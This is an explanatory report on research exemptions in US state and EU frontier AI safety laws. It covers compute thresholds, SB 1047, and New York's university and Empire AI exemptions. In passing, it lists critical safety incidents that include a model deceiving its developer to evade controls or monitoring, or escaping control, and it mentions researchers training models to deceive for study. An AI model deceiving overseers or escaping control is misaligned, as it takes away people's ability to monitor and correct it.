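# Academic Research Exemptions in AI Safety Laws and the Oversight of Dual-Use Research

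## What frontier AI laws require and what a research exemption does

Frontier AI laws place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, mainly so that governments and the public learn of catastrophic risks in time to act. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter with similar aims. Universities also train AI models, sometimes in partnership with the companies these laws target, so each legislature has to decide whether universities owe the same duties. A research exemption is a clause that excludes research, or those who do it, from a law.

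The hard cases mostly involve dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design a therapeutic protein might help someone else design a toxin. Research also differs in its aim. Capability work, such as developing a better training method, makes AI systems able to do more, while other research studies existing systems or tries to make them safer.

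In practice, safety work is hard to separate from capability work. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise regulators not to ignore the computation that developers spend on safety training. They argue that safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and that outsiders often cannot tell which effect a technique will have. An exemption for safety research would face the same problem.

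A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. A developer can shut down a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

### Frontier models and training compute

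The three state laws share the same definition of a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, defines it as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, its output is general, and users can adapt it to many different tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

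A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators use it as a proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues describe its practical advantages: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders have some ways to check it. Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold applies to well-funded organisations. But it is becoming a worse proxy, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, and some recent models owe part of their ability to long computation when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

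Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four. If the developer trains on the same data several times, its tokens are counted each time.

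A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens would need an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, two per cent over the state threshold. That margin is smaller than the error in most estimates. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, accepts figures accurate to within 30 per cent, and the state acts prescribe no method of estimation.

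A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only the parameters used for each token count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model above used 10^11 of its parameters for each token, the same training data would give about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, although the published file of weights would be just as large.

A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. With the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for roughly three months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to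 exceed 10^26 operations.

### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's act, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the original with California's wording, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of early December 2026, only the California act is in force.

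| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
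| Highest civil penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Clause exempting universities | None | Yes | None |

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A model card, the summary document that developers commonly publish with a model, is enough if it covers these points. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, which includes putting its weights online. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and keeps it to itself does not have to publish a transparency report.

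It does owe incident reports. The acts recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

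Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. To count as catastrophic, a risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

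Large frontier developers have more duties than other frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do if it does, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they manage the risks of using the model inside the company. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York and Illinois also require them to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

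The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has met these transparency and framework duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits audit fees that depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

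None of the three acts forbids anyone to train or release a model because it is dangerous, and none requires a licence or a safety test. New York's original text barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that bar, as Cooley notes. An exemption from these laws therefore frees a university only from disclosure, reporting and, in Illinois, audit. The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, so a developer below the revenue threshold that skips its transparency report breaks the law but risks no civil penalty.

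Congress could override much of this state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026 that would adopt most of the state duties as federal law and suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models.

### The ways a law can release research

The simplest way to write an academic research exemption is to name the institutions it covers. New York does this for accredited colleges and universities in the state and for Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. A regulator can look up a university's accreditation, but will find it harder to determine whether a given project is the university's own and whether it is academic research.

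California reaches a similar result without mentioning universities in its definitions. A university that never trains a model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, and one that does but has modest revenue avoids the heavier duties. For a university below it, a size threshold has the same effect as an exemption, though strictly speaking the law never applied. The federal draft would add a second threshold by counting only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue as frontier developers.

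A law's coverage can also depend on the purpose of the work. The EU act exempts models and systems that serve only scientific research. The state laws have a small exception of this type in their definitions of deployment, which exclude giving a model to a third party mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching" to that list, a word that appears in neither California's act nor New York's. Purpose is the hardest of these facts for outsiders to verify, because the best evidence is usually the developer's own account.

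Other rules depend on the stage the work has reached. The EU act has a separate exclusion for research and testing before a product goes on the market, and the states' transparency report is due only at release. California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed before SB 53, would have applied much earlier, requiring safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before initial training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A rule based on stage provides a clear date, but a developer can turn an experimental model into a product in an afternoon without changing its weights.

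American export controls exempt "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share without restriction. This reasoning suits journal articles better than models. Publishing the weights of a hazardous model makes it available to everyone, so a rule that favors openness could exempt the riskiest projects first.

The remaining approach regulates research according to its hazard. Rules on dangerous pathogens apply to listed organisms and certain kinds of experiment, in universities and companies alike, and do not cover research that involves nothing on the list. This means more work for the regulator, who has to know in advance what is dangerous and keep the list current. Legislators can combine these approaches, and New York's clause already does, since it depends on both the kind of institution and what the institution is doing.

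### Two hypothetical cases

The sections that follow apply each kind of rule to the same two invented projects.

In the joint-training case, a private university in New York and a company together train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. On the H100 figures above, that would occupy 25,000 chips for about six months. The training compute is twice the threshold in the state laws, so the model is clearly a frontier model. It is unclear which of the two developers trained it, and whether an exemption for one affects the other. The example uses a private university because "person" in New York's RAISE Act covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a state university might fall outside the act regardless of the exemption.

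In the biology-model case, a university laboratory trains an AI model on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biological material, and publishes the weights. Training takes 2 × 10^24 operations, about what a model with 40 billion parameters would need for a little over 8 trillion tokens. That is a fiftieth of the state threshold, and a model trained only on biological sequences may not count as a foundation model. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. In the findings at the start of SB 53 (AGORA copy), they acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

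## Why legislators exempt universities

The European Union justifies its exemption in Recital 25 of the AI Act's preamble, on the grounds that the act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. American legislators have explained their reasons less, and most of the case for exempting universities comes from the debate around their bills. The arguments are that universities train few large models, that their laboratories have no compliance staff, and that the public depends on academics to check companies' safety claims. Legislators also have a political reason, since academics can do a lot of damage to a bill they think threatens their work.

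### Freedom of research

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. The Charter binds EU legislators, so the Court of Justice could strike down a part of the AI Act that breached it. The court enforced the article in 2020, when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. It held that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individual scholars.

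Article 52 of the Charter lets legislators restrict this freedom if they do so by law, leave its essence intact, and act in proportion to a legitimate public aim. A duty to report the theft of a dangerous model would very likely meet these conditions, while a ban on training models for research would need a much better justification. Article 13 protects scientific research without specifying who does it, so it supports an exemption for scientific purposes, like the EU's, better than one for universities, like New York's.

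The US Constitution has no equivalent clause. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), a case about loyalty requirements for university staff in New York, the Supreme Court called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment, which protects speech. That clearly helps a scientist who wants to publish, but it is much less clear that it protects the experiment that comes before publication, and the Court has never decided the question. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in the 1970s that the First Amendment must protect experiments at least to some extent, because a government that could forbid an experiment could suppress its findings before anyone had them. Even on that view, the state can prevent physical harm by regulating how scientists work. A court that treated research as expressive conduct would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which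 allows a restriction if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens expression no more than necessary.

AI models are hard to place in this scheme. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn what an author thinks, although publishing them does let other scientists examine and reproduce a result.

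The state AI laws mostly compel disclosure, which companies can challenge on the same constitutional grounds as universities. In 2024 the social media company X persuaded a federal appeals court that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Universities and companies such as OpenAI could both object to a compulsory safety framework on similar grounds. Freedom of research is a serious argument against laws that restrict what scientists may study or publish, but it is a weak argument against a duty to file reports and gives little reason to exempt only universities from one.

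### Few universities train large models

Universities now build almost none of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87, universities produced one, collaborations between the two produced five, and other organisations produced two. Between 2014 and 2025, Google alone produced 191 notable models, while the most productive universities, Tsinghua and Stanford, produced 26 each. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations, so the list is not complete. It also includes models of any size, and most are too small to be covered by a law that starts at 10^26 operations.

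Hardware is the main obstacle to reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* and found that they typically had one to eight chips for days or weeks at a time. Few could use Nvidia's H100. A laboratory with eight H100s, running at half of peak speed as assumed earlier, would need about 800 years to reach the threshold. Some universities share much larger clusters, but even the biggest known academic training runs fall well short of it.

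Legislators can reasonably conclude that an exemption does the public little harm at present. In the same figures, notable models built jointly by universities and companies outnumbered purely academic ones by five to one in 2025. These collaborations would probably be the main users of an exemption, because the corporate partner is the most likely source of enough chips to reach the threshold. An exemption meant for a professor and some graduate students would therefore matter most in something like the joint-training case, where it is least clear that the work is academic.

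### Laboratories without lawyers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a model with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million. A company can spread that cost over its sales, but a university laboratory might have to take a researcher off other work.

Complying with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, could have been a heavy burden. Besides the safety protocol and the means of shutdown, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to secure a model against sophisticated, well-funded attackers before training it. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance. Its chief technology officer, a position university laboratories don't usually have, or someone more senior would have had to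 sign the statement.

The laws that states have since enacted require less. Many academic groups already publish model cards, which can satisfy the basic transparency duty. The biggest universities exceed the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Columbia and New York University each take in several billion dollars a year, so without an exemption either would presumably become a large frontier developer by training a frontier model. But even if a laboratory has no legal staff of its own, universities of that size have lawyers and offices that handle export controls, hazardous materials and experiments on people.

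A project large enough to fall under these laws should be able to afford compliance. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 56 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, and a few compliance salaries would add perhaps one per cent. The argument that compliance costs too much is much stronger for small projects such as the biology-model case, which the state laws don't cover. That argument would become important if legislators began to regulate models by hazard instead of size, as they already do with pathogens.

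### Independent safety research

Companies have an interest in finding their own products safe, so the public needs outsiders to check them. Such checks are already difficult. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI warns that such secrecy limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results, audit development and verify safety claims. Some safety research also looks alarming to people who don't know its purpose. To study deception, for example, researchers may train a model to deceive and then test whether they can detect it. A regulator who misunderstood this work could easily obstruct research that makes AI safer.

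Most academic safety researchers study models that someone else trained. California's definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so testing or lightly fine-tuning another developer's model creates no duties. Even SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation.

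An exemption therefore gives most of these researchers nothing new. They need access to companies' models and to information about how companies built and tested them. Disclosure laws can provide some of that information. If a university trained a frontier model, exempting it from disclosure would leave academics at other institutions with less to examine.

### The dispute over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions covered models trained with 10^26 operations and models with similar performance. Academics had good reason to worry about the performance criterion, because better training methods let a small new model match a much larger old one. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that May, Wiener (2024) acknowledged "good faith concerns" about burdens on academic researchers and promised to explore changes clarifying that academics not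 spending "massive resources" on training would face no new requirements. According to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is ‘not looking to cover startups’*, he then announced that the bill would cover only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train.

The best-known academic objection came after these changes, when Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wrote that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that she was also reportedly developing an AI start-up. In a commentary for Fortune, Li (2024) objected to the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". Academics and their students rely on open-weight models, and she expected developers to stop sharing and building on models that someone might later disable. She accepted that academic models fell below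 the bill's threshold, but predicted that universities would cross it if public investment in their computing grew.

Wiener had answered Li's shutdown argument before she made it, explaining in his May letter that the bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies in its possession. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, repeated the point in August in *Setting the Record Straight*, its reply to members of Congress who opposed the bill. In the reply, Gandhi added that a developer who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out in an open letter replying to Li that she had not made clear how many of the requirements applied only to training runs above $100 million.

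The text was less clear than the bill's supporters suggested. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that a June amendment limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives under the developer's control, but did not apply that limit to the phrase "a covered model". The final amendments did. Li's reading was therefore defensible when she published it, though it was wrong about the bill that passed.

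The amendment did not resolve her broader worry about open models. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder where a jury might find that publishing a dangerous model showed a lack of reasonable care. Companies such as Meta might then have published fewer models, leaving academics with fewer to study. A university exemption would not have helped, because the developers withholding models would have been companies.

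SB 1047 had no explicit exemption for universities. It defined a developer as a "person" who trained a covered model, and a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. The University of California, a state institution, therefore seems not to have been covered, while Stanford, a private one, would have been if it spent $100 million on a model. The bill also reserved two of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for academics with AI expertise, and it set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to serve researchers and start-ups. If CalCompute had given universities enough computing power, it could eventually have brought about the situation Li described, in which public money takes a university over the threshold.

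Academics disagreed about the bill. Nine days after Li's article, Fortune (2024) published a defence of it by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. Bengio also joined Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and dozens of other professors, postdocs and students in urging Newsom to sign. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues wrote that scientists in other fields sometimes decide that a piece of research carries more risk than benefit, and that the same might become true of some AI research. A group of Caltech researchers objected that developers could not give the safety assurances that an earlier version of the bill required.

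Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. If anything, that objection supports including more academic work. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener's office lists Li among its leaders. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no university exemption either. It kept the plan for CalCompute and dropped the shutdown requirement.

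### The AI Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act

New York's legislators did write an exemption, but the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open AI development, campaigned against the bill anyway. Its members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Hugging Face and many universities, among them New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon. The group's earlier *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* cited its member universities' use of open models as one reason to oppose the California bill.

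In a June 2025 letter, the AI Alliance told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in the state, and that training compute was "a bad proxy for actual risk" (AI Alliance, 2025). The letter did not mention the academic exemption. After the bill passed, the group bought advertisements warning that the bill would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in the state. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an investigation for The Verge, Field (2025) used Meta's public ad library to estimate that the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000. The advertisements began on 23 November and may have reached more than two million people.

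On its campaign website, AI Alliance acknowledged that the bill exempted colleges and universities engaged in academic research, but argued that this was not enough. It claimed that most of the advances behind New York's AI industry came from company laboratories, often working closely with academics. It warned that these laboratories might leave the state or end their collaborations there if they faced duties that their university partners did not. The group also criticised the exemption for doing nothing about safety risks from models that academics produce.

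Companies supply much of the computing and engineering for joint projects, so a law that drove them away could hurt a university it formally exempted. But the AI Alliance named no collaboration at risk. The Alliance also described the bill as covering frontier models that a company deployed or operated in New York, wherever the company had built them. A company could not have escaped the main duties by leaving a project at Cornell unless it also gave up its New York customers.

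Field asked nine of the member institutions whether they knew they were inadvertently part of the campaign. Only Northeastern University responded, and it had provided no comment by the time the article appeared. The lack of comment doesn't show whether the institutions supported the advertisements or had heard of them. Field also describes financial and other ties between several of the universities and AI companies, but most of her examples involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the AI Alliance members she names.

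Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that December. No public evidence shows that the AI Alliance's advertisements influenced her, and a much larger political fund backed by technology investors was separately campaigning against one of the bill's sponsors. The university exemption remained in the amended act.

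### Certainty as computing gets cheaper

Even if no university trains a frontier model today, defenders of New York's exemption can justify it with Li's argument about size, that universities may cross the threshold later. This could happen without the increase in public funding that she hoped for. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $112 million today would cost about $7 million in ten years, which a large research grant could cover. A university that is planning a computing centre or negotiating a long partnership with a company would like to know now whether its future models will bring new legal duties.

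SB 1047 instead used a price test, which would have exempted cheap models however much computing they used. Brookings explains that legislators added the test because falling prices would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the law. The bill would also have had a state agency update the compute threshold every year. According to the AI Alliance, the original RAISE Act had a $100 million price test too, but the definition that New York later took from California relies only on a threshold of 10^26 operations. New York therefore still exempts universities but no longer has a provision that would protect all small developers from falling prices.

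Cheaper computing doesn't make a model less dangerous. A university that performs 10^26 operations in 2036 will probably have better algorithms than the companies that first did so in 2025, and will get a more capable model from them. That model may be harmless compared with the most advanced models of the time, or it may still be able to help someone make a weapon. If officials raise the threshold for everyone, they have to decide which is true. A permanent exemption assures universities that they will stay exempt without anyone making that judgement.

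## New York's exemption for accredited universities

New York's legislature has written its university exemption twice, first in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, and again in the changes that Governor Hochul required. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York lawmakers call such changes chapter amendments. The governor signs the bill, and the legislature then passes a second one to correct it. No court has ruled on either version, so the consequences described here are interpretations of the wording.

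New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) puts the exemption in its definition of a "large developer", which excludes accredited colleges and universities "to the extent that" they are "engaging in academic research". The 2026 version, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), puts it in a separate section of exceptions, section 1426, which opens with "Nothing in this article shall apply to". Hochul signed the Senate's copy of the 2026 bill, S8828, which has the same exemption.

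| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Universities covered | Any accredited one | Accredited ones "in New York state" |
| Work covered | Academic research | Academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models" |
| What the university escapes | Being a "large developer" | The whole article |
| Empire AI | No mention | Exempt, with no limit to research |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Takes over the developer's duties | No provision |

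Exempting universities from the whole article mostly preserves the result of the 2025 text, so this change matters less than the others in the table. In 2025 only large developers had any duties, so a university excluded from that category had none. The 2026 text also gives some duties to smaller frontier developers. Under the old exemption wording, a university that trained a frontier model would still have had to provide transparency and incident reports.

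### Accreditation and academic research

Neither text defines "accredited". In the United States, accrediting agencies review a college's teaching, finances and governance, and the federal Department of Education decides which agencies to recognise. Accreditors don't examine how a laboratory protects model weights, so accreditation is no evidence that a training run is safe. A for-profit college can be accredited, while a research institute without degree students normally can't, even if its scientists are careful.

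Neither text defines "academic research" either. A court could consider whether the scientists will publish their results, who is paying, who does the work, or whether anyone expects to sell the product. Suppose a company pays for a project, doctoral students carry it out, and the university delays publication by six months so that the company can file patents. A court would consider the project academic if it relied on publication, but might not if it relied on funding. Legislators could have borrowed a definition from export control, where "fundamental research" depends mainly on publication.

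The words "regarding artificial intelligence models", which legislators added in 2026, also make the exemption's scope unclear. A computer scientist who trains a frontier model to test a new training method is plainly doing research on AI models, but a medical school that trains one to study disease is arguably doing research on disease and using the model as a tool. If the added words exclude the medical school, New York regulates its medical research while exempting research on making AI models more capable.

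A judge could avoid this by holding that anyone who builds a frontier model for a study is also researching AI models. The findings at the start of the 2026 text support this broader reading, because they list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate modelling among the benefits that legislators hope to get from AI. But courts usually assume that legislators add words for a reason, which favours the narrower reading. General rules of interpretation don't settle the question, because courts tend to read exceptions to protective laws narrowly but also tend to resolve doubts about penalties in favour of the defendant, a rule that a university in this position could invoke.

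### When only part of a university's work is exempt

The statute exempts accredited colleges and universities only "to the extent" that they engage in academic research. A university can therefore be exempt for a study in its computer science department and covered for a product that its commercial office sells. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* summarises the clause more broadly, describing accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research as exempt. Taken literally, that would exempt every research university from the whole law.

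The division is hard to apply to a model that is trained for research and later sold commercially. Suppose a university trains a frontier model to study reasoning, then sells hospitals access to it a year later. The exemption seems to end with the sale, because selling access is not academic research. The university would then count as a frontier developer, because it "has trained" a frontier model. On this reading, it would have to report critical safety incidents and, if it had not already deployed the model before the sale, publish a transparency report.

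The university's lawyers could answer that "nothing in this article" includes the article's definitions. If the definitions never applied to the training, the training never made the university a frontier developer, and a later sale can't change that. This argument is weaker, because it would give "to the extent" almost no effect once training had finished. But it isn't frivolous, and a regulator would have to defeat it before collecting a penalty.

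The order of events also matters, because the transparency report is required only for a new or substantially modified model. If the university first publishes the weights as part of a study, that release is probably exempt. When it later sells access to the same weights, it can argue that the model is no longer new. It might then never have to provide the report, although a company that took the same two steps would have had to provide one when it published the weights.

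A university decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. It does not have to apply, notify the state or record its reasons. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed, but an exempt university would not appear on it. Officials might not know that the university had trained a frontier model unless it published a paper or someone complained.

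### Who gets no exemption

The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would therefore apply if the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a frontier model in Massachusetts and New Yorkers ran it. The 2025 text would have exempted MIT's academic research, but the 2026 text does not. Columbia would be exempt if it did the same work. The exemption seems to depend on where the university is rather than where its computers are, so Columbia would probably keep it if it rented chips in Texas. It is less clear whether a university with its main campus elsewhere and a branch in Manhattan would be exempt.

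A private university in another state might challenge this difference under the US Constitution, which courts interpret as barring states from discriminating against interstate commerce. The Supreme Court applied this rule to protect a nonprofit in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), striking down a Maine property-tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly the state's own residents. New York would argue that a reporting duty is not a tax and that free academic research is hardly commerce. The second argument would be weaker for a project with a corporate partner.

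Public universities may not need the exemption, because the act's list of who counts as a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. On that reading, the act does not cover the State University of New York (SUNY) or the University of California. Oddly, a frontier model from Berkeley would then be free of the act, while one from Stanford would be subject to it and one from Columbia would be exempt as long as the work was academic research on AI models.

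This reading is uncertain because "corporation" is also on the list, and SUNY is legally a corporation that the state created. Much of SUNY's grant money passes through the Research Foundation for SUNY, a private nonprofit that is a "person" but not a college. If the foundation signed the contracts for a training run, a regulator could ask whether it had trained the model, and the foundation would have no accreditation to rely on.

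Neither text exempts nonprofit laboratories. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, for example, would not be exempt because it is not a college, even though it publishes its models' weights, data and training code, which is more than most university groups do. The burden on such a laboratory would be modest. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to file only the basic reports unless its revenue made it a large frontier developer.

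### Empire AI

The 2026 text also exempts Empire AI, a partnership that gives New York's researchers shared computing power. Hochul launched it in April 2024. CNYBJ's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* lists seven founding institutions: Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, SUNY, the City University of New York and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. It had ten members by December 2025, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025).

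The state committed $275 million to Empire AI. StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center* reports that, under the original plan, Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer would each add $25 million. *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI*, which the governor's office published in October 2024, says that a gift from the Simons Foundation let research begin sooner.

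Empire AI's second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. The governor's office calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). It is still small compared with the machines companies use to train frontier models. If an H100 chip with its share of servers and networking costs $40,000, then $40 million buys 1,000 of them, which would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations. Newer chips that did twice as much computation for the same money would still need about three years, during which the machine could run no other project.

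The exemption covers a "consortium" and an "institute", as defined in the state's economic development law, which Public.Law reproduces in *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 361* (2024). The consortium is a not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the institute, a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo. Legislators did not write "to the extent" here or mention academic research, so the RAISE Act would not apply even if the consortium's own staff trained a frontier model and sold it to a bank. The economic development law gives the institute the purpose of responsible research for "ethical and public interest uses", but this does not replace the safety reports that the exemption removes.

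The people who train models on Empire AI's machines will mostly work for its members, which the exemption does not mention. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that a company that only hosts someone else's model is not a frontier developer. By the same logic, the consortium does not train a model by lending its chips to a Cornell professor, so the professor's project would have to qualify under the university clause. The Flatiron Institute does not seem to be an accredited college, so a frontier model that its scientists trained at Buffalo would probably be subject to the act.

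Businesses may also use Empire AI's supercomputing equipment. A start-up that trained a model on it would be the developer and could not claim the consortium's exemption. Under *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II*, a report on the project must give the number of small businesses with access to the equipment, list research areas, and assess whether the contract holder is meeting the terms of its state contract. The state therefore has some oversight of Empire AI, though mainly as an investment.

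Empire AI will also support research on AI safety. In January 2026, SUNY announced that Binghamton University would open a centre for technical research on the safety, security and transparency of AI models. The centre could use the consortium's computers, but no normal project there would come near 10^26 operations on Beta. For now, the exemption matters to Empire AI mainly because its computing capacity may grow.

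### Companies that acquire a university's model

Under the 2025 text, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took over the duties from then on. A company that bought a finished model from an exempt university would therefore not have inherited the exemption.

The rule would have been easy to avoid. Universities often keep a right to use their inventions in teaching and research when they license them. A university that kept this right would not have given up every right, so the company would not have become the developer. An exclusive licence would have had the same effect. The rule also covered only transfers by a "person", so it may never have applied to a sale by SUNY.

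The 2026 text has no such rule, and since a buyer has not trained the model, it is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine lists businesses that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models as outside the definition. The list does not mention outright purchase, but the same reasoning applies.

A buyer that keeps training the model could become a frontier developer. Suppose a company buys a university's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The statute adds the two figures, so the modified model is a frontier model with 2.02 × 10^26 operations. But whether the company is a frontier developer also depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. It has used a fiftieth of the threshold, so it is probably not a frontier developer. The state could argue that the original training should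 count towards the company's total, because the statute counts that training when it measures the model. The wording favours the company, and under the state's reading the company would owe the same reports after a day of fine-tuning as after a year of training.

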